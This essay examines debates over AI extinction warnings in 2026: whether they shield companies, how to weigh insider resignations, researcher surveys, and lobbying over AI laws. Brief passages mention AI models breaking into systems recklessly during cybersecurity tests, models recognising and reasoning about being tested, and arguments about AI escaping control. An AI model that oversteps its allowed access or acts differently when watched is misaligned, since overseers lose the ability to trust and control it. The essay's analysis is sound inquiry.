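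The most systematic evidence comes from Bareis and colleagues, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed what AI depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and the power of large companies. The papers usually treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. This is a serious gap, because the companies that own the data centres will decide what gets built.

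The review is weaker evidence that such talk protects companies from blame. A paper about how a machine might escape control will naturally focus on the machine, just as a paper on how a virus spreads may not mention the laboratory that released it. The reviewers searched two academic databases, which leave out many books, reports and blog posts, and they were looking for what the papers omitted. They didn't measure whether any judge, official or newspaper reader blamed a company less because of such talk.

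The best reply to the responsibility claim is that a machine's independence need not excuse its owner. In English and American law, a person who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was well built. The rule is strict because the tiger can act on its own. A public warning should also weaken a company's defence, because the company can't later plead that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

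Campaigners against existential risk have often drawn this conclusion themselves. The 2023 letter that called for a pause also called for liability when AI causes harm. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction, helped draft the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. Bareis and colleagues, who dislike the bill's alarmist language, report that it would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. The statement on extinction supports the critics better. It refers to "the risk of extinction from AI" without mentioning AI's developers, and the heads of three companies that develop AI signed it.

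Companies can also try to blame a machine without any talk of takeover. In 2022 Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discounted fare. When Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay. One small case can't prove much about the law in general, but it shows that a company has tried the excuse the critics fear, that an ordinary chatbot was enough to try it with, and that a tribunal can reject it.

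The break-ins during cybersecurity tests are a harder case. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport calls OpenAI's conduct in one hacking test negligent. He compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He thinks the company probably told itself the risk was excusable because it believed it was on the way to superintelligence. On this account, the belief causes present harm by making recklessness seem worthwhile.

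Newport is right to ask what the company did, but engineers also have to ask what the model did. A report on Anthropic's incidents needed to cover both the people who connected the models to the internet and the models' recklessness, which could recur in a correctly configured test.

Swoboda and colleagues see a related problem in the argument that AI is dangerous only because of human failings. If every accident counts as a human failing once someone traces the decisions behind it far enough back, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. They add that harm could arise from the work of many separate researchers who each acted reasonably. It would be fair to say that people caused that harm, but hard to say who should answer for it.

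Critics are right that describing AI as an agent can hide the people behind it, and much academic writing on existential risk does leave them out. But they are mostly wrong that the warnings shield companies from responsibility. There is little evidence that talk of takeover has led courts or governments to excuse a company, and some of the people who warn most loudly have tried to make companies more liable. The harm the critics describe does not require bad faith, since people readily speak of software as if it had a mind.

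Legal liability addresses only part of the complaint, because a court can hold a company responsible for what its model does while the people whose work went into the model remain invisible. Lanier was also thinking of the millions of translators whose work trains translation software, usually without their knowledge or any payment. O'Sullivan makes a similar point about the workers, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse and other violence so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

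## How much weight do warnings from AI insiders deserve?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it safely.

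In his most quoted post, about his colleagues' views, Jacob Coxon wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) quotes him as expecting superhuman systems to arrive soon and be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

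Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within two hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that this is a personal estimate. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

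Other insiders gave warnings too. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that employees are more worried the more senior they are, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not estimate the probability of extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

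These replies are strong evidence that many people at the leading companies are afraid, but that doesn't settle whether their fear is justified.

### Was it a marketing stunt?

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was planning to follow. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, remarks that the companies' founders had worried about extinction for years, but the public was hearing that it was urgent just as the share sales approached. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Émile Torres, who distrusts the industry for nearly opposite reasons, also saw what looked like a coordinated effort, and in *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) suspects people who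 hold the TESCREAL ideologies of organising it.

There is some evidence of coordination. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. The blogger attributes this to a press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. People who leave a job with a message often arrange one.

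An embargo shows that Coxon wanted publicity, but not that Anthropic wanted him to have it. If the company planned the episode, it chose to have a departing employee call it irresponsible and its head of alignment science admit to having no plan, a few weeks before asking investors for money. That would be a strange way to advertise, though the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch doesn't rule it out. A campaign by people who want stricter rules for AI would explain the timing at least as well.

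Coxon's finances also count against the marketing theory. He told Axios, in Mills (2026), *Scoop*, that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares and that he left after four, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise if warnings of extinction excite investors in AI generally, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

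Coxon's short time at Anthropic also limits what he could have seen there. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a jibe from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer had the length wrong, and Coxon had worked at OpenAI for much longer. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

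Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were frightened and not marketing anything. The news site Zeteo, which collected the posts, reasonably asked whether they would still do it once the share sale had made them rich. Coxon actually gave up shares, which is much stronger evidence of sincerity than Thomas's statement that he would.

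Nathan Hamiel, a sceptic, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), but he thinks Coxon sincerely believes it because of the influence of his workplace. This is a better objection than the charge of marketing because it is consistent with Coxon's loss of his shares. People will make sacrifices for a false belief they absorbed from colleagues as readily as for a true one.

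### What a motive does to a warning

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to make it. A plumber who would earn money by replacing your boiler may still be right that it is leaking gas. But the plumber's word is weaker evidence than that of an equally skilled neighbour with nothing to sell, because the plumber might have said the same thing even if the boiler were fine.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the discount. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is great, and then an insider warns you. Two numbers matter: how likely the insider was to warn if the danger is great, and how likely if it isn't. Set the former at 0.9 and call the latter f. The new probability is

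(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are very dangerous, and insiders warn about 90 of those. They also warn about a fraction f of the other 900. If f is 0.1, they raise 90 false alarms, so half of all warnings are true. If f is 0.6 because they benefit from warning, they raise 540 false alarms, and one in seven warnings is true.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is great | Chance of warning if it isn't (f) | Chance of great danger, after the warning |
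|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Would warn whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. A self-interested warning is weaker evidence than a disinterested one, and a warning that the speaker would have given whether or not the danger was real leaves the probability at 10%. A warning should lower the probability only if companies are more likely to warn about harmless products than about dangerous ones. Critics sometimes overlook this and write as if a company's interest in frightening people were a reason to feel safe.

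The same discount applies to people who profit from denying the danger. Suppose a speaker with nothing at stake would say there is little to fear with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.1 if the danger is great. Hearing them say so lowers the 10% chance of great danger to about 1%. If the speaker invests in AI start-ups that strict safety laws would hurt, and would therefore say the same with probability 0.6 even if the danger were great, the chance falls only to about 7%. If they would say it whatever the facts, the chance stays at 10%. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's warning because Anthropic might gain from it should also discount the dismissal from Sacks, a former venture capitalist.

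Colleagues' influence can raise f, as money can. If Hamiel is right, people at an AI company come to believe in extinction whether or not the evidence is good, because everyone they respect believes it. Coxon's lost shares are a good reason to take him out of the second row of the table, but he may still belong in the third.

Public resignations are also subject to selection. Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, and even if the danger were small, one of them would probably come to fear it and resign in public. One such resignation is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large. Hubinger's reply is more informative because anyone who wanted to know how alignment was going could have chosen to ask the head of alignment science before knowing what he would say.

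Several warnings should count for more than one, but how much more depends on whether the insiders reached their views independently. Suppose five insiders each gain from warning, as in the second row. If they reached their views independently, their warnings together would raise the 10% to about 46%, nearly as much as a single disinterested warning would. If they all got the idea from the same books and colleagues, the five warnings should count for hardly more than one. The people who backed Coxon mostly worked at two or three companies and had read much the same things, so their combined weight is probably closer to that of one warning than to that of five independent ones.

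Hubinger's most valuable statement may be the one that got less attention, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. He runs that work, and the admission embarrasses both him and his employer, so he would have had every reason to mention a good plan if one existed. Readers can therefore take the statement almost at face value. It doesn't show that superintelligence is coming or that it would kill anyone, but it removes one reason to think someone has the problem under control.

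### Does building AI make someone an expert on extinction?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the press gave Coxon and Hubinger far too much authority. He complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer only gasped. Ball blames the industry, which he says has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, until the men believed it themselves. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

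They are right that training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction. An estimate like Hubinger's depends on a series of judgements. Some are about AI, such as how fast models are improving, whether alignment methods work, and how models behave when nothing suggests they are being watched. Others are about whether a pathogen could kill everyone, how armies and governments would react, and how long a machine could keep a power station running without people. Coxon could speak from experience about the AI questions. He told Axios that models now know when researchers are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He has no more expertise than most people on the other questions.

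AI insiders are in a similar position to an engineer at a chemical plant. She may have no idea how many people a leak would kill, which is a question for toxicologists and emergency planners. But if she says that the safety valve doesn't work, the town should listen. Insiders' warnings likewise deserve the most weight when they concern safety failures in the systems they work on.

The objection also applies to everyone else, including linguists and science writers, because nobody has expertise in the whole chain. So Ball and Bender give a good reason to distrust the figure of 10%, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a figure of 0.1%. The subtitle of Ball's article calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has helped to spread that story, but Ball also mentions warnings from Hawking and Bostrom, neither of whom worked for an AI company.

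Other critics have asked what the insiders are predicting. Marks had written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asks what outcome could be similarly bad. A permanent loss of control over the future might be, but Marks's phrase doesn't specify. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) adds that a predicted date needs its own argument. For AI to kill everyone by 2030, someone must build and use a dangerous enough system before then, and the system must defeat every safeguard and carry out the killing in time. Hubinger's three-sentence post included neither such assumptions nor the observations that would change the forecast, and Davila Montenegro argues that a credible forecast includes both.

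People with a proven record of forecasting have been much less worried than AI experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in prediction contests, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%. The contests mostly reward predictions about the next few months or years, so nobody knows whether the skill carries over to unprecedented events many decades away. Still, the eightfold gap is a good reason to hesitate before accepting the AI experts' estimate.

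### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys reduce selection bias because they also reach researchers who would never post a warning. The results of three surveys appear to contradict each other.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Hubinger's estimate is fairly ordinary by comparison, although it covered only a single decade.

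In June and July 2024, a University College London team surveyed researchers who had written AI papers, asking about their worries instead of asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

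In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the smallest of the three surveys, Field (2025) questioned 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students to find the reasons for the disagreement. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

| Survey | Respondents | Kind of question | Result |
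|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778, in 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar | Median of 5% or 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260, in 2024 | One biggest worry, in their own words | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | 111, published in 2025 | Agree or disagree with set statements | 77% said researchers should be concerned; 43% called the risks overstated |

The two large surveys could both be accurate, although the London team presents its 3.4% as a corrective to talk of extinction. Asked for their biggest worry about the house, most homeowners would probably mention the mortgage or the roof, and very few would mention fire. Yet nearly all of them would have fire insurance and would put the chance of a serious fire above zero. In the same way, a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% and of misinformation at close to 100% could name misinformation when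 asked for their biggest worry.

The other figures in the London survey support this reading. Only 4.5% of respondents named bias as their main worry, 4.0% privacy and 1.3% damage to the environment. The low figure for bias doesn't mean that AI researchers think it is imaginary, and the same is true of extinction, which almost as many respondents named.

AI Impacts got similar results when it asked a similar question. It listed eleven scenarios and asked respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Differences in the questions seem to explain most of the difference between the surveys.

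The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put a further 4.0% under "alignment and control", and smaller groups under "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and unspecified worries about safety. Together these come to 12% at most, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. That is well below the nearly 25% who mentioned some form of misuse or overuse, but several times the number in the headlines. Karanam, the survey's main coder, partly agrees, writing in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

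### Can anyone put a number on it?

Asking experts for a probability also has problems. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says he declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many questions came from a "doomer" perspective. In some, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

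Dietterich's complaint about the built-in assumption is fair for some questions, but the questions directly about extinction did not include it, and respondents gave much the same answers to them. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because someone who has never thought through how AI could cause extinction can still type "5%" and may mean little more than "I can't rule it out".

The survey's results suggest that many of the estimates are unreliable. One group of respondents estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or something similar by any route, and another estimated the chance of this happening because humans couldn't control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet 51% of those asked about loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about any route. Random variation could explain a gap that small, but Nolan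 notes that in the 2022 edition the typical answer was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for every occupation by 2116. The two events are almost the same, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They also describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

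Critics have also attacked the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, and suspects that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the research, and her colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. AI Impacts has also received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, which might affect what it asks. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether researchers believe in the risk, and that she has written in detail about the arguments against it.

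None of the three samples is representative. Roughly one in seven of the people AI Impacts invited took part, one in ten of Field's, and fewer than one in twelve of the London team's. People who answer surveys about AI's dangers may well care more about them than those who don't. Most respondents to the London survey worked at universities, so it is also weak evidence about the laboratories where Coxon and Hubinger worked. Those who worked for companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which would be odd if the industry as a whole were trying to frighten people.

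Field found that respondents fell into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. People in the first camp knew less of the theory. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the premises of the takeover argument, or knew only the name. Field infers that better explanations would make more researchers concerned.

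That may be so, but the link could also run the other way. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, just as believers in astrology know more of its terms than astronomers do. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Even with these doubts, if 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think people overstate the danger, at least 20% must hold both views, seeing the warnings as exaggerated but the risk as still worth working on.

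## Do AI companies gain from saying their product could end humanity?

Warnings of extinction might help an AI company sell its product (the sales claim) or win rules that hold back its competitors (the capture claim). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want different things from governments, so a claim that is true of one may not be true of the others.

### A warning that doubles as an advertisement

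In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, which is hard to justify for a product whose main virtue is making fewer mistakes than last year's. He writes that if a technology could wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails.

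The argument works only if customers or investors reason this way, and Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that customers do. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials encourage people to use AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies use them to sell convenience, although they may make a different case to investors.

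The economics blogger Noah Smith has the opposite intuition. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman pitching a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family and might do something worse.

In *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column, Brian Merchant expected OpenAI to earn most of its money from large companies, which would sign up if they thought they couldn't survive the coming upheaval without AI. These companies would be afraid of being left behind, which is different from being afraid of extinction. A finance director who thinks a rival is about to automate its accounts has a good reason to buy AI, but thinking that AI will kill everyone gives her no such reason. Talk of extinction would help sell AI to these companies only if it made the upheaval more believable.

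### Models too dangerous to release

Critics have suspected AI companies of raising alarm to promote their products since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Its warning was about harms such as fake news and spam rather than human extinction. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

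Academics who worked on language were mostly unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get into the news. The announcement suddenly brought OpenAI to public attention, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

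OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's finding is less reassuring than it seems, because the full model had been unavailable for nine months. But no flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed the release. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave a version half its size. OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading but overestimated how close this model had come.

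It is hard to say whether OpenAI gained from GPT-2's notoriety. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it five months later, but nobody has shown that the notoriety influenced the investment.

Dario Amodei was one of the researchers who announced GPT-2, and he was running Anthropic when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

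Later evidence supports this warning much better than the one about GPT-2. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has not changed, so the number they exploit has doubled along with the total.

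The protection that the restricted release was meant to provide has come more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

A true warning can still be good publicity. Anthropic gave up some revenue by holding Mythos Preview back, but doing so also let every large company know that it had an unusually capable model. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview both made headlines, but only Mythos Preview was very dangerous, so headlines are no guide to how dangerous a model is. Tests by people outside the company are a much better guide.

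### The market and the public in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, which means slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that when the stock market opened on Monday, the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Marvell fell between 5% and 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1% and 2%. Nvidia lost 3.36% that day, or $176.6 billion in market value, according to 郑 (2026) in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

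That is a poor test of whether the warnings help sell AI, though it hardly looks like successful advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded, so nobody could see what investors thought of the companies giving the warnings. The share prices of their big shareholders give no clear signal either. Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and Alphabet rose that morning while Amazon fell.

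Investors also seem to have been reacting to a possible slowdown rather than to the risk of extinction. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had, while companies that sell chips would lose orders. An investor who expected AI to kill everyone would have had no reason to prefer Alphabet, which buys chips, to Nvidia, which sells them.

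There was plenty of other bad news that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Nvidia had already fallen by about 5% in the four trading days before Amodei's essay could have had any effect. In late August, a single forecast of its future revenue had added $441.5 billion to its value in a day, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September. A researcher would need many warnings, made on days with little other news, to isolate their effect.

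The public noticed the warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI gained more prominence among the public in one week than in the previous year. But the attention does not seem to have brought trust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog on money in politics, said the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that nobody asked for.

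AI was unpopular before September, and many of its opponents care more about electricity bills and jobs than about extinction, so the warnings can't be the only cause of its unpopularity. None of these polls measured trust in particular companies before and after the warnings, but there is little sign that the warnings won over the public. If they help AI companies at all, it is probably by attracting investors and corporate buyers, and nobody has yet separated that effect from the appeal of what the models can do.

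### How a safety rule can favour a large firm

The capture claim starts from sound economics. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hold a licence, and the tests, lawyers and security needed to get one cost $20 million a year, regardless of the developer's size. Both developers in the table charge each customer $240 a year.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 50 million | 50,000 |
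| Annual revenue | $12 billion | $12 million |
| Cost of the licence | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost per customer | 40 cents | $400 |

The large developer could absorb the cost or add a few cents to each monthly bill. The small one would owe more than its entire revenue, so it would close or sell itself to the large one, even if its model were safe. Waiting for approval does similar damage, since a start-up may run out of money during a six-month review that would barely affect a large company.

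Legislators can avoid most of this with an exemption. If the law applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the small developer would pay nothing. A company that grew past the threshold would owe $20 million, at most 4% of its revenue. So whether a safety law protects the leading firms depends heavily on which companies it covers.

The American bills that come closest to fitting the capture claim all have cost or revenue thresholds. SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which he signed a year later, and New York's RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If anything, these thresholds help smaller rivals.

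### What the companies asked for and what they fought

Some of the best evidence for the claim of regulatory capture is Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when he said a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had the best-known model in the world and would have obtained a licence much more easily than a newcomer.

His company's later conduct fits the claim much less well, because a company using fear to win strict rules would be unlikely to fight the strictest law on offer, the EU's AI Act. Within days Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, although he soon withdrew the threat. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the act, arguing that the law shouldn't treat general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's own as high-risk by default. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring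 companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

SB 1047, which would have made large AI companies legally liable, is an even better test. Andrew Ng and other critics objected that it would burden open models, because developers would have stayed responsible for some versions that other people had modified. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though it kept its best models closed and could have benefited from a burden on open ones. Musk supported it, although he owned an AI company too. Newsom vetoed the bill, and one reason he gave was that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

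| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | A federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Signed | Opposed it without a strong federal standard |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Favoured |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | Favoured |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign | Favoured |

The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Proposals to override state AI laws have come up repeatedly. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that supporters of the override were soon planning another attempt.

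OpenAI, Google and Meta therefore responded to proposed regulation much as large companies usually do. They sought fewer rules, or one national set in place of fifty state ones. Either outcome can also benefit the leading firms at the public's expense, but the companies argued for it mainly by citing innovation and competition with China. Meta, whose leaders didn't sign the statement on extinction, took the hardest line against the rules in the table.

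Anthropic is a harder case, because it warns the loudest and asks for the most regulation. It wants governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that act unsafely and eventually be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These rules would bind Anthropic too. But it has also tried to soften rules, suggesting a change to California's SB 1047 that would have limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.

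Anthropic could gain in two ways. It endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it was already publishing one, so the law added little burden. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published frameworks too, so this advantage is small. Its position on China matters more. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Both would hurt the Chinese developers that make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic cites national security, and its reasons may be good, but on this issue its warnings also serve its commercial interest.

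David Sacks made a sharper accusation after Amodei's September essay. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, since they were building the technology, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products.

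Both dangers are real, because an agreement among the leading companies to hold back could also keep prices high, and a company with a government licence could try to use it as a defence in court. However, the market analyst Dan Ives pointed out that if the leading companies slowed down together, rivals such as Meta could use the time to catch up. In July, Anthropic had asked for civil penalties, not immunity from lawsuits. The European Union is also about to try Sacks's alternative. From 9 December it will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

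Other critics think the warnings are meant to prevent regulation. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls them a "misdirection play" that hides the executives' reluctance to regulate themselves. By demanding national or even global rules, which may never come, the companies can avoid stricter standards they could adopt tomorrow. This explanation fits OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 better than the claim of regulatory capture does, because the company called for licensing in general but resisted particular laws. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic backed a state law that legislators were about to pass.

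### The money in the 2026 elections

Political spending is a better guide to what companies want than speeches are, because speeches cost little. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, opposed each other over AI in 2026.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March. Four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm is an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

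Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it goes towards electing candidates. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network, according to Sledge. The network's priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no override of state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $1.9 million in separate spending by Meta by June, though this figure should be treated with caution.

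The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which represents the industry's opponents of regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

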